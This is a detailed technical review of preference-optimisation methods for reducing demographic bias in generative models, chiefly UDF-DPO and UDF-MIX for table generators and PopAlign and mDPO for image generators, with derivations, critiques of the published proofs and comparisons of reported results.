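Li and colleagues' UDF-DPO (for "universal debiasing framework") trains language models that generate tables. It labels preference pairs by calculating how much a row adds to the statistical link between attributes such as gender and income. Human labellers couldn't do this by eye, because nobody can judge whether a single row describing a high-earning man is biased. The method also needs no deliberately biased text. Li and colleagues also propose UDF-MIX, which has the same goal but leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

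### The objective

Li and colleagues first sort the columns of a table into three sets: protected attributes, $s$, such as gender and race; advantaged features, $d$, such as income and education; and the remaining features, $u$, which may differ freely between demographic groups. Someone has to choose this split before training, and the choice involves a judgement about fairness. If occupation is in $u$, the generator can keep generating different jobs for men and women.

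Let $p$ be the reference model, which is the generator after ordinary training on real data, and $q$ the model under training. The objective is

$$\min_q \; I_q(s,d) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the mutual information between all the protected attributes and all the advantaged features in the rows that $q$ produces. The second keeps $q$ close to the original generator so that the rows stay realistic. As in DPO, a larger β keeps $q$ closer to the original.

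Minimising mutual information between whole groups of columns covers many prediction tasks at once. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, which remove the link between one protected attribute and one target.

Mutual information (MI) is usually hard to minimise because calculating it requires the probability of each combination of values. Unlike language models, many table generators can produce rows but can't give their probabilities, so researchers have to estimate MI from samples.

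### Reading probabilities from a table generator

UDF-DPO starts from GReaT, the generator from *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators* (Borisov, Seßler and colleagues, 2022). It is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on table rows written as sentences, such as "Gender is Male, Income is 50K".

A program finds the probability that a man has a high income by prompting the model with "Gender is Male, Income is" and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) that spell out the value. For the probability of a high income regardless of gender, it uses the prompt "Income is".

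The second opening works because GReaT shuffles the columns of every training row, so some training rows begin with income. Shuffling may make the generator worse, though. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that column order affects which conditional relationships appear in training. *Privately generating tabular data using language models* (2023) found that a fixed order seemed to work better than a random one, perhaps because training could then focus on precise dependencies. UDF-DPO relies on the model having learned those dependencies accurately.

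The probabilities are exact in that they are the model's own predictions, but they can change with the order of the columns. For example, the model might predict a 0.55 probability of high income when income comes first, but an average of 0.50 across men and women when gender comes first. The calculated mutual information then depends on which figure the program uses. Averaging over the protected groups avoids this problem, and takes little compute when gender and race are the only protected attributes.

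### Scoring and pairing rows

MI is the average PMI of the rows that the model produces. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising the average of this reward:

$$r(s,d) = -\text{PMI}(s,d) = -\log \frac{q(d \mid s)}{q(d)}$$

In the gender and income table from the first section, a row with a high-income man has a PMI of 0.470, so it scores −0.470. A row with a high-income woman has a PMI of −0.916, so it scores 0.916. The woman's row is preferred by a margin of 1.386, because the model should produce more rows like hers and fewer like his.

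When the features are independent, every row has a reward of zero, and a high reward marks a combination that is too rare. Li and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe a high reward as a sign that the features are essentially independent.

Each round of UDF-DPO has four steps:

1. The current model generates a set of rows.
2. A program scores each row using the current model's probabilities.
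3. The program picks two rows at random. If their scores differ by more than a set threshold, the higher-scoring row becomes the preferred one and the other the rejected one. It repeats this to build a dataset.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the next round starts with new rows.

The higher-scoring row in a pair always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model that Rafailov and colleagues assume, a row that scored 1.386 higher would win only 80% of the time. If a model were trained with UDF-DPO on one fixed set of pairs until it reached the optimum, it would therefore produce only high-income women and low-income men.

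Generating and scoring new rows each round guards against this. As high-income women become more common, their score falls. When income and sex are independent, every score is zero, so no pairs remain to train on. If training overshoots and women start to out-earn men, the labels in the next round favour high-income men.

The threshold leaves some bias in place. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would stop finding pairs in the income table once 62% of men and 38% of women had high incomes, a parity gap of 0.24. Li and colleagues do not report the threshold they used.

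### Does the derivation hold up?

The paper's step-by-step listing of UDF-DPO mistakenly omits the minus sign from the reward, giving it as $\log\,[q(d \mid s)/q(d)]$ in both the preprint and the version published at the EMNLP conference. Following the listing literally would mean preferring the high-income man, which would strengthen the link between gender and income. Since bias fell in the experiments, the code presumably used the correct sign.

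A more serious problem is the direction of the KL divergence. DPO's formula comes from a penalty on the reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. The objective above uses the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, but Li and colleagues still train with DPO.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out what the loss should be for other divergences. With forward KL, the implicit reward of an output $y$ is $-\beta\,p(y)/q(y)$ instead of $\beta \log\,[q(y)/p(y)]$, which gives

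$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)} - \beta\,\frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)}\right)\right]$$

The two losses have the same gradient at the start of training, when $p$ and $q$ are equal, but the gradients diverge as the model changes. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has to represent a reward difference of 1.386. Under DPO, the odds of the preferred row relative to the rejected row must rise by a factor of about a million. Under the forward-KL loss, the rejected row's probability only has to fall to about a fifteenth of its original value if the preferred row's probability stays the same.

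Forward KL therefore does more to stop a model from dropping outputs altogether. In a dialogue experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the forward-KL loss gave more varied answers than the reverse-KL loss (entropy 13.01 against 12.25) but followed the preferences less well (54.3% accuracy against 67.2%). Variety matters in synthetic data, which should include unusual people as well as typical ones. UDF-DPO lacks the protection against dropped outputs that its stated objective would provide.

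The difference can be small. In the income table with β at 1, the best model under the stated objective would raise the two rare combinations from 20% to 34.5% of all rows. With the penalty reversed, they would make up 33.3%.

The derivation also has to deal with a reward that changes during training. DPO assumes a fixed reward for each output, but PMI depends on the model's own probabilities. Li and colleagues do not justify treating it as fixed, although a short calculation does. By the product rule, the gradient of MI has two parts:

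$$\nabla I_q = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{PMI}(s,d)\,\nabla \log q(s,d)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla\,\text{PMI}(s,d)\big]$$

The second part is the effect of the changing reward. Since PMI is $\log q(s,d) - \log q(s) - \log q(d)$, this part contains three average gradients of log-probabilities. Each is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla \log q] = \sum q\,\frac{\nabla q}{q} = \nabla \sum q = \nabla 1 = 0$$

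The remaining first part is the policy gradient that reinforcement learning would use if every row's PMI were a fixed score. Treating the reward as fixed therefore gives exactly the right direction for the current model.

The old PMI scores give the right direction for reducing MI only until the model changes. In the income table, let the share of rare combinations rise from 20%. MI and the average of the old scores at first fall at the same rate. When the share reaches 50%, MI is zero, but the average of the old scores is −0.223 and still falling. At 100%, that average reaches its minimum of −0.916, even though gender determines income completely and MI is at its maximum of 0.693. The scores must therefore be recomputed frequently as the model changes.

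DPO does not follow the policy gradient exactly, because it uses only which row in each pair scored higher. In the first round, when the trained and reference models are the same, a DPO step on random pairs is roughly a policy gradient step with each row's score replaced by its rank, so higher-scoring rows still get at least as much weight as lower-scoring ones. If the model can adjust each row's probability separately, a small enough step will lower MI.

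This argument supports UDF-DPO better than DPO's usual derivation does. *f-PO* (2024) points out that the usual derivation assumes the model has reached its optimum, which isn't guaranteed early in training. UDF-DPO replaces its pairs every round, probably well before the model reaches that optimum. The UDF-DPO paper doesn't specify whether the reference model is also replaced each round. If it is, β limits the change in each round but not the total distance from the original generator.

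### UDF-MIX

UDF-MIX changes only one step of generation. The model first produces the protected attributes, then the advantaged features, and then everything else:

$$p(s,d,u) = p(s)\;p(d \mid s)\;p(u \mid s,d)$$

The link between $s$ and $d$ comes from the middle step, so UDF-MIX replaces it with a mixture:

$$q(d \mid s) = \lambda_s\,p(d) + (1-\lambda_s)\,p(d \mid s)$$

For each row, the generator in effect draws an income independently of gender with probability $\lambda_s$, and otherwise draws one in the usual way. A small neural network sets $\lambda_s$ for each protected group and each value of β, so users can change β without retraining.

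With λ at 0.5 in the income table, 65% of men and 35% of women would have high incomes, which is the halved parity gap from the first section. The MI is then 0.046 and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.054. Their sum, 0.100, is less than the original MI of 0.193.

Li and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the original MI:

$$I_q(s,d) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \le I_p(s,d)$$

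The proof depends on the convexity of KL divergence, which means that the divergence to or from a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences for its parts. For each group, let $K_s$ be the divergence from $p(d \mid s)$ to $p(d)$. The average of $K_s$ over the groups is the original MI. Convexity gives two inequalities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(d \mid s)\,\|\,q(d \mid s)\big) \le \lambda_s K_s$$

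$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(d \mid s)\,\|\,p(d)\big) \le (1-\lambda_s)K_s$$

Averaging the left side of the first inequality over the groups gives the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, since the two models differ only in the middle step. Averaging the left side of the second gives the new MI plus the divergence from $q(d)$ to $p(d)$. That divergence can't be negative, so the second average is at least the new MI. Adding the two averages gives the bound, because the weights $\lambda_s$ and $1-\lambda_s$ add up to 1.

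The published proof has a gap here. It assumes λ is the same for every group, which makes $q(d)$ equal to $p(d)$, but the method lets λ vary. The version above covers both cases, so the theorem is still true.

However, the bound is weak, because leaving the generator unchanged also satisfies it, with the original MI and a KL divergence of zero. The theorem guarantees that no choice of λ makes the total worse than that. It doesn't limit how much accuracy a classifier loses when trained on the new data.

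It is also unclear whether UDF-MIX is a preference method. According to the paper's text, UDF-MIX trains with the DPO loss, but in the step-by-step listing it minimises the original objective directly. If the listing is correct, UDF-MIX needs no preference pairs and has no mismatch in the direction of the KL divergence.

Li and colleagues report that UDF-DPO generally performs better than UDF-MIX and suggest that its flexibility may be the reason. UDF-DPO can reduce MI by changing the link between income and the protected groups, but also by changing the overall distribution of income or the groups' shares. Changing the shares can reduce MI without making anything fairer. If 99% of the people in the income table were men, and 80% of men and 20% of women still had high incomes, MI would fall from 0.193 to 0.008, but the parity gap would still be 0.6. The KL penalty discourages such an extreme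 change, but the MI term alone would reward it. UDF-MIX can't reduce MI this way because it keeps the original shares.

### Independent columns don't guarantee fair predictions

People often use synthetic data to train classifiers. Zero mutual information between gender and income in that data doesn't guarantee that a classifier's predictions will be independent of gender, because the classifier predicts income from other columns, some of which may be related to gender in the real world.

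Suppose the income table also has a job-type column, and 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners have job A, among both men and women. UDF-MIX with λ at 1 makes gender and income independent but does not change the relationship between job type and income. A classifier trained on the new data therefore learns to predict a high income for people with job A. In the real population, where men earn more, 74% of men and 26% of women have job A, so the classifier has a parity gap of 0.48. A classifier trained on the original data would make the same predictions.

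Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, therefore argue that researchers should test classifiers trained on synthetic data on the real population. Their own generator, DECAF, uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each feature to the features it influences. The DECAF-DP version aims for demographic parity by cutting the links between the prediction target and any feature related to the protected attribute, which would include job type. This removes useful information too. In their test on census data, DECAF-DP reduced the parity gap from 0.180 to 0.001, but AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.672. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks high earners above low earners, and 0.5 is chance.)

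Li and colleagues also measured the fairness of classifiers, which is more informative than measuring MI in the synthetic data alone. But they do not say whether the classifiers made predictions about real or synthetic people. In the job example, the parity gap would be 0.48 for real people and zero for synthetic ones.

### Tests on three datasets

Li and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the basis for GReaT and both UDF methods. They tested three datasets:

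- **Adult** has census data. The protected attributes were gender and race, and the advantaged features were income and education.
- **Credit Approval** has credit applications. The protected attributes were again gender and race, and the advantaged features were approval and employment status.
- **Student Performance** has school records. The protected attributes were age, gender and each parent's job, and the advantaged features were grades from two periods.

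Besides GReaT, the UDF methods were compared with DECAF-DP, TabFairGAN and FairGAN. All three are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce rows that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

Each dataset had two prediction tasks. The researchers gave the three fairness baselines information about only the first, so the second tested whether the reduction in bias carried over to another task. For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network on the synthetic data and measured its accuracy and fairness.

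These are the results for the disclosed tasks, with β set to 1 for the UDF methods. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the parity gap in percentage points.

| Training data | Adult: income by gender | Credit: approval by race | Student: first grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 84.1 / 19.8 | 86.1 / 25.9 | 87.3 / 8.9 |
| GReaT | 84.3 / 17.3 | 87.4 / 23.4 | 85.2 / 7.0 |
| DECAF-DP | 76.0 / 1.1 | 85.9 / 2.2 | 62.2 / 3.0 |
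| TabFairGAN | 80.6 / 4.2 | 82.3 / 4.2 | 78.4 / 5.9 |
| FairGAN | 75.7 / 6.3 | 84.2 / 3.4 | 76.4 / 6.3 |
| UDF-DPO | 81.7 / 9.0 | 80.1 / 17.1 | 78.8 / 5.1 |
| UDF-MIX | 82.0 / 5.5 | unreliable | 79.4 / 6.2 |

The paper's UDF-MIX figures for Credit are unreliable. They match the figures for Adult to two decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Both UDF methods reduced the parity gap relative to GReaT but also lowered accuracy. On Adult, UDF-DPO roughly halved the gap, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. DECAF-DP had the smallest gap on all three datasets, and on Credit it was also more accurate than UDF-DPO.

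DECAF-DP's result on Adult is not very impressive, because its accuracy and parity gap are close to those of a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so that classifier would have an accuracy of about 76% and no parity gap. However, DECAF-DP's AUROC of 0.868 shows that its scores still ranked people well.

GReaT may have made the original bias worse. On the income task, Li and colleagues estimated the MI between gender and the classifier's predictions at 7.01 for GReaT's data, compared with 2.52 for the real data. It was 1.20 with UDF-DPO and 0.10 with UDF-MIX. The paper doesn't give the units, but MI with a two-valued gender variable can't exceed 0.693 nats, so the figures are probably in hundredths.

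The other measures give mixed support. The equalised odds gap rose from 11.2 points for the real data to 19.8 for GReaT, but the parity gap fell slightly. A parity gap of 17.3 points allows an MI of at most about 0.067 nats, so an estimate of 0.070 is probably too high.

The undisclosed tasks matter more for the claim that the UDF methods are universal:

| Training data | Adult: education by race | Credit: employment by gender | Student: second grade |
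|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 69.8 / 7.3 | 96.8 / 30.3 | 96.1 / 9.4 |
| GReaT | 67.6 / 7.1 | 96.0 / 29.0 | 94.3 / 8.2 |
| DECAF-DP | 57.5 / 9.3 | 83.8 / 15.4 | 72.2 / 5.8 |
| TabFairGAN | 68.4 / 8.1 | 83.7 / 18.3 | 88.3 / 8.4 |
| FairGAN | 44.4 / 22.9 | 73.6 / 19.6 | 89.2 / 8.8 |
| UDF-DPO | 65.3 / 5.4 | 85.4 / 9.4 | 90.2 / 6.2 |
| UDF-MIX | 65.7 / 8.0 | 71.1 / 7.9 | 90.3 / 6.1 |

UDF-DPO did best on Credit, where it cut the gap from 29.0 to 9.4 points and was more accurate than the three fairness baselines. On the student data, DECAF-DP had a slightly smaller gap but was 18 points less accurate.

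The evidence from Adult is weaker. UDF-DPO reduced the gap by only 1.7 points, less than the reported variation of 2.6 points in its result. With UDF-MIX, the gap was larger than with GReaT, even though the estimated MI fell from 0.60 to 0.38. FairGAN's accuracy was below 50% on a yes-or-no question, so its data predicted education poorly and its large gap is weak evidence about fairness.

The second task was withheld only from the fairness baselines, since Li and colleagues had already listed education and race among the features that the UDF methods should make independent. The experiment shows that one round of training can cover several known targets, but it doesn't test whether training can cover a target that nobody anticipated.

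The comparison also understates what DECAF can do. Van Breugel and colleagues designed it to cut links when it generates data, after training, so it can produce a new dataset for a different target without retraining. Li and colleagues, however, write that methods of this kind need retraining for each new target. A fairer test would have let DECAF-DP cut the links for the second task as well. UDF-DPO would still have the advantage of needing no causal graph and covering all the listed targets in one dataset.

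Both UDF methods train quickly at this scale. UDF-DPO took about 400 seconds for five epochs and UDF-MIX about 65 seconds, though UDF-MIX was slightly slower at generating data. Neither time includes the original training of GReaT.

The baselines date from 2018 to 2022, and newer generators may be stronger. Yang et al. (2025), in *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, balance the joint distribution of the target and attributes such as sex and race. They report improvements of more than 10% over existing methods on two fairness measures. Li and colleagues did not compare against this model.

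## The case for comparing sets of outputs instead of single outputs

UDF-DPO scores a single row against the generator's whole distribution, but a person comparing two pictures can't do that. Li, Singh and Grover, who developed PopAlign for image generators, argue that ordinary preference pairs are therefore the wrong data for correcting a skewed mix of people. Their example is SDXL, the 2023 image generator that produced 6 women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers. Labellers have no reason to prefer a male or a female doctor, so their votes would split evenly and DPO would leave the 94-to-6 mix unchanged.

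Suppose a labeller compares sets of two pictures, and prefers a set with one man and one woman to a set with two men or a set with two women. Let each picture of a man have a reward $r_m$ and each picture of a woman a reward $r_f$, and let a set's reward be the sum of its pictures' rewards. The first preference requires $r_m + r_f > 2r_m$, so $r_f$ must be larger than $r_m$. The second requires $r_m$ to be larger than $r_f$, so no rewards for single pictures can satisfy both.

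Rewards for single pictures can still balance a particular model, as the income table showed, but someone has to calculate them from the model's existing skew. Pictures of women doctors would need an extra reward of β ln(0.94/0.06), or about 2.75β. In an occupation that the model draws as 60% men, pictures of women would need only about 0.41β.

### How PopAlign works

PopAlign builds on Diffusion-DPO, which compares how well the trained and reference models predict the noise in each picture. Let $E_\theta(y)$ be the squared error of the trained model's prediction for picture $y$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The loss, which Pham and colleagues give in full, is

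$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[E_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - E_\theta(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[E_{\text{ref}}(y_l) - E_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Each expression in square brackets replaces a log-ratio from ordinary DPO. This works because each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, whose log-probability falls in proportion to the squared error.

PopAlign compares two sets of pictures instead of two single pictures. SDXL can't easily produce a fair set by chance. If 6% of its doctors are women, only about one in 500 sets of ten doctors would include four or more women. Li, Singh and Grover therefore put the identities into the prompts. They had ChatGPT write 300 prompts that mention no gender or race, such as "a botanist cataloging plant species in a dense forest". They then added words for two genders and six racial categories to make identity-specific versions.

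SDXL generated 10 pictures per identity-specific prompt for the winning sets and 100 per neutral prompt for the losing sets. A face detector and a classifier then filtered the pictures, removing many astronauts, for example, because helmets hid their faces. During training, every picture has the neutral prompt as its caption, so the model learns to generate a female botanist when asked only for a botanist.

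The Bradley-Terry model now applies to sets. If $Y_w$ is the winning set and $Y_l$ the losing one, the chance that the first wins is $\sigma(r(Y_w) - r(Y_l))$. The algebra behind DPO works as before, with the probability of a set in place of the probability of an output. Since the generator draws each picture independently, a set's probability is the product of its pictures' probabilities, and its log-ratio is a sum. For sets of $N$ pictures, the loss is

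$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \rho_\theta(y_w^i) - \beta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \rho_\theta(y_l^i)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. Calculating this takes a lot of memory, because all $2N$ pictures have to go through the model together.

Jensen's inequality removes that requirement. The function $\log \sigma$ is concave, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values. In a diffusion model with $T$ denoising steps, the expression inside σ is a sum of $2NT$ terms, one for each step of each picture. Writing the sum as an average gives

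$$\log \sigma(\ldots) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\gamma\,\beta'\big(\log \rho_\theta(y) - \mu\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad \beta' = 2NT\beta$$

Here $\log \rho_\theta(y)$ covers one denoising step of one picture, and γ is +1 for a picture from a winning set and −1 for a picture from a losing set. The constant μ can have any value because the two sets are equally large, so it cancels out of the set-level sum. PopAlign sets μ to the average log-ratio in the current batch. Training maximises the right-hand side. The last inequality in the published proof is reversed, but the bound is correct.

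### Does the final loss still compare sets?

In one sense, PopAlign has returned to training on single samples, because its final loss is computed on one picture at a time, each labelled good or bad. Swapping pictures between two winning sets for the same prompt would therefore leave the average loss unchanged. Diffusion-KTO, from *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), uses the same kind of label, recorded as likes and dislikes.

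The problem arises before Jensen's inequality is applied, when the set's probability is written as a product. The set's implicit reward is then a sum of rewards for single pictures, and a sum can't represent a preference for a pair with one man and one woman over both a pair of men and a pair of women.

PopAlign can still balance the doctors, because its labels contain information about the mix. Suppose the winning sets are half women and the losing sets 6% women. With equal numbers of winning and losing pictures, a picture of a woman has a good label 89% of the time, and a picture of a man has a bad label 65% of the time. The loss is the one used to train a classifier to tell winning pictures from losing ones. If $p_w(y)$ and $p_l(y)$ are the probabilities of a picture in the two kinds of set, it reaches its minimum when

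$$\beta'\big(\log \rho_\theta(y) - \mu\big) = \log \frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}$$

The losing pictures come from the reference model, so $p_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If β′ is 1 and μ can take its best value, the solution is $\pi_\theta = p_w$. The trained model then reproduces the mix in the winning sets, so half its doctors are women. With the batch average as μ, the share would be slightly below half, and a larger β′ would leave more of the original skew. The calculation treats a picture's probability as a single number, so it is only a rough guide to training on denoising steps.

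Ordinary DPO could use the same information by pairing a random picture from a winning set with a random picture from a losing set and labelling the first as the winner. Among pairs that show one man and one woman, the picture of the woman wins 94% of the time. With β at 1, DPO's optimum multiplies women's odds by 0.94/0.06, which again makes half the doctors women. The objection to pairs therefore applies to labels based on looking at the two pictures, but not to those based on knowing which set each picture belongs to.

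Comparing large sets directly can be worse than using the loss derived from Jensen's inequality. Suppose every winning set has 50 women in 100 pictures of doctors and every losing set has 6. The set-level loss then depends on 44 times the difference between women's and men's log-ratios. It keeps falling as that difference grows, even after women make up nearly all the doctors, because no losing set contains more women than a winning one. Jensen's inequality saves memory and replaces this loss, which has no minimum, with one that has a sensible target.

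### Tests on three bell curves and on SDXL

Li, Singh and Grover first tried PopAlign on a one-dimensional distribution made of three bell curves, to which the reference model gave about 67%, 24% and 9% of the probability. The outer two curves represented a pair of groups, such as men and women. The middle one represented something unrelated, such as trees, and did not appear in the preference data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the winning examples and PopAlign both balanced the outer curves, but only PopAlign kept the middle one.

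The difference comes from the formulas. SFT maximises the probability of the winning examples, so moving probability from the middle curve to the outer ones improves its objective. In PopAlign, that shift would raise every example's log-ratio equally, and subtracting μ would cancel the gain.

This test probably exaggerates the danger of SFT for image generators, where the prompt already specifies whether to draw a doctor or a tree. On prompts from real users, many of them unrelated to gender or race, SFT lowered SDXL's score on HPS, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, from 36.2 to 33.9. PopAlign lowered it to 35.4.

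The main test used 100 new neutral prompts, with 100 pictures for each. Discrepancy is the distance between the ideal shares and the average shares that a classifier measures, so lower is better. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| SFT | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
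| DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

PopAlign reduced both discrepancies the most and kept SDXL's image quality. With two genders and a target of equal shares, a discrepancy of 0.417 corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20, and 0.184 to about 63 to 37, so some imbalance remained. The formula averages over all the pictures, so prompts that produce mostly men could cancel out prompts that produce mostly women.

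Making outputs more varied in general was not enough to eliminate the race discrepancy. CADS and Dynamic-CFG, two sampling methods that do this without retraining the image generator, lowered it only to 0.641 and 0.552, respectively.

The DPO row doesn't show whether comparing sets works better than comparing pairs, because that model learned from human preferences about image quality, not from PopAlign's balanced and skewed sets. SFT is a better comparison because it used the same winning pictures. That comparison shows that the losing pictures, the reference model, or both helped, but not that comparing sets did.

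Although PopAlign trains a model to vary gender, the model rarely changed a gender that the user had specified. When prompts specified an identity, the classifier's label matched the prompt for 98.0% of PopAlign's pictures, compared with 99.8% for SDXL and 95.1% for SFT.

People also compared sets of five pictures from SDXL and PopAlign. They generally judged PopAlign's sets fairer and the two models about equal in quality. However, they were asked to consider variety in colour and subject matter as well as race and gender, so the fairness ratings partly measure variety in general.

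### Testing sets against pairs from the same data

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing comparison. It introduces mDPO, a method similar to PopAlign but developed independently, which averages the log-ratios within each set and puts the difference between the two averages into the DPO loss. Unlike PopAlign, mDPO keeps the whole set inside the sigmoid σ, so every picture in a set gets the same weight in a training step.

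They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, on 40 occupations and tested it on 10 others. Each winning set had six pictures, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The losing pictures came from the original model. For the DPO comparison, they used one picture from each set instead of six. The table gives the Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen pictures show different groups. Equal shares would give 0.5 for gender and 0.667 for race.

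| | Original | SFT | DPO, single pictures | mDPO, sets of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 |

Single pairs produced 71% of mDPO's improvement for gender and 82% for race. Most of the benefit therefore came from building balanced winning sets, and comparing them as sets added less. The size of that extra benefit is uncertain because there were only 10 test occupations and no error bars.

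Wang and colleagues' experiment with random numbers supports the same conclusion. Llama 3 8B, asked for a random number, chose 7 far too often, so they trained it to prefer groups of evenly spread numbers over uneven groups. The mDPO model gave more even answers than the DPO model on 80% of test prompts, and the set version of IPO gave more even answers than ordinary IPO on 95%. But ordinary DPO and IPO, trained on pairs of single numbers from the same groups, also gave more even answers than SFT on 98% or 99% of prompts, even though neither number in a pair is a better random number than the other.

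Comparing sets can also help when some preference labels are wrong, an advantage that has little to do with fairness. In a test of general answer quality, Wang and colleagues labelled every answer from a 70-billion-parameter model as better than every answer from an 8-billion-parameter one. Some of those labels were wrong, and averaging over a set reduced their effect. When GPT-4o judged each comparison instead, sets were no better than single answers.

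*Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) extends DPO to sets of accepted and rejected answers, and proves that bias in an attribute such as length falls as the number of answers per prompt grows. The proof assumes that the accepted answers are independent draws from the right distribution. Larger sets therefore reduce bias from chance differences among a few answers, but they can't correct a skew in the distribution the answers come from.

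### What the winning sets leave out

Someone has to decide what a balanced set contains, and PopAlign relied on classifiers with two genders and six racial categories. Li, Singh and Grover warn that PopAlign could create new bias against non-binary people and smaller ethnic groups, who may be missing from the preference data. The classifiers also judge appearance, which may not match how a person identifies.

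They suggest replacing the classifier with a person. Starting from a set of pictures, a program would replace one at random, and the person would accept the change if it made the set fairer. This would collect human judgements about sets, including their qualities that no classifier covers. They considered the procedure too expensive to test.

Equal shares aren't always the right target. The researchers avoided prompts about US presidents in the 1800s, for example, because showing a woman as president would misrepresent history.

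PopAlign's separate figures for gender and race could also hide a joint imbalance. If half the people were white men and half were black women, the gender figure would be perfect. *Multi-Group Proportional Representations for Text-to-Image Models* addresses this by measuring the group whose share deviates most from the target. These groups can combine several attributes.

An image generator can show men and women equally often but still depict them differently. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared pictures from prompts that named both a gender and an occupation. The four generators they tested tended to show men doing the job and women posing for the camera. They did not test SDXL, but PopAlign's winning sets come from the same kind of prompt. Training on those sets could teach the model to draw more women as doctors, but to draw them posing.

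Chakraborty and colleagues also found a way to reduce the difference. In the first steps of generation, their method averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman, so both pictures have the same layout. It then generates the rest of the picture for the requested gender. This removed 79% to 97% of the measured difference in pose, activity and similar features, and at least 95% of pictures still showed the requested gender. The method needs no training, so developers could use it to make better winning sets.

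### Pairs without a winner

The problem that PopAlign addresses has persisted since SDXL. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that newer image generators built on language models have a stronger demographic skew than conventional ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, worked on models that both interpret and generate images. They kept pairs but removed the winner. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman for the same neutral prompt, their loss is

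$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \log\Big[1 + \big(\sigma(\log \text{OR}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

where OR is the model's odds of generating the first picture divided by its odds of generating the second. The loss is zero when the odds are equal and rises if either picture becomes more likely. Labellers therefore don't have to choose between two acceptable pictures. However, the loss equalises the probabilities of particular pictures, which doesn't guarantee equal shares for the groups.

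They first fine-tuned a model called VILA-U on balanced synthetic pictures and then applied this loss. The gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.89 to 0.25, but fine-tuning alone had already reduced it to 0.27. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the result with the extra loss was slightly worse for race (0.26 against 0.23) and slightly better when they targeted gender and race together (0.15 against 0.17). As in the test of mDPO, most of the reduction in bias came from fine-tuning on the balanced pictures.

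For text, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss but changes how it chooses the preference pairs. The method generates a pool of responses to each prompt and scores each one by how much it differs from the rest. It then uses these scores and a quality score to choose the preferred and rejected responses. Like UDF-DPO, the method puts information about the whole distribution into the label for a single output.

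*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO often favours the majority view among the people whose preferences supply the training data. It proposes calibrating the model to the group's range of beliefs before training it to give answers that match each belief.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the set

Comparing groups of outputs doesn't by itself solve the problem with sums. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to groups of images, but defines a group's reward as a weighted sum of its images' rewards. With fixed weights, this reward has the same limitation as PopAlign's product of probabilities.

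Two reinforcement learning methods from 2026 instead make the value of a picture depend on the other pictures in its group. Both have to generate new pictures throughout training, but DPO does not.

The simpler one is Fair-GRPO, from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*. The generator draws $N$ pictures for a prompt and a classifier counts the $N_k$ pictures in each category. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the basic reward for a picture in category $k$ is

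$$r_k = \log \frac{N - N_k}{N_k}$$

In a group of 15 men and one woman, each man's picture scores −2.71 and the woman's scores 2.71. With eight of each, every picture scores zero, and if women become the majority, the signs reverse. The reward therefore pushes the model towards balance, and no one has to calculate the original skew in advance.

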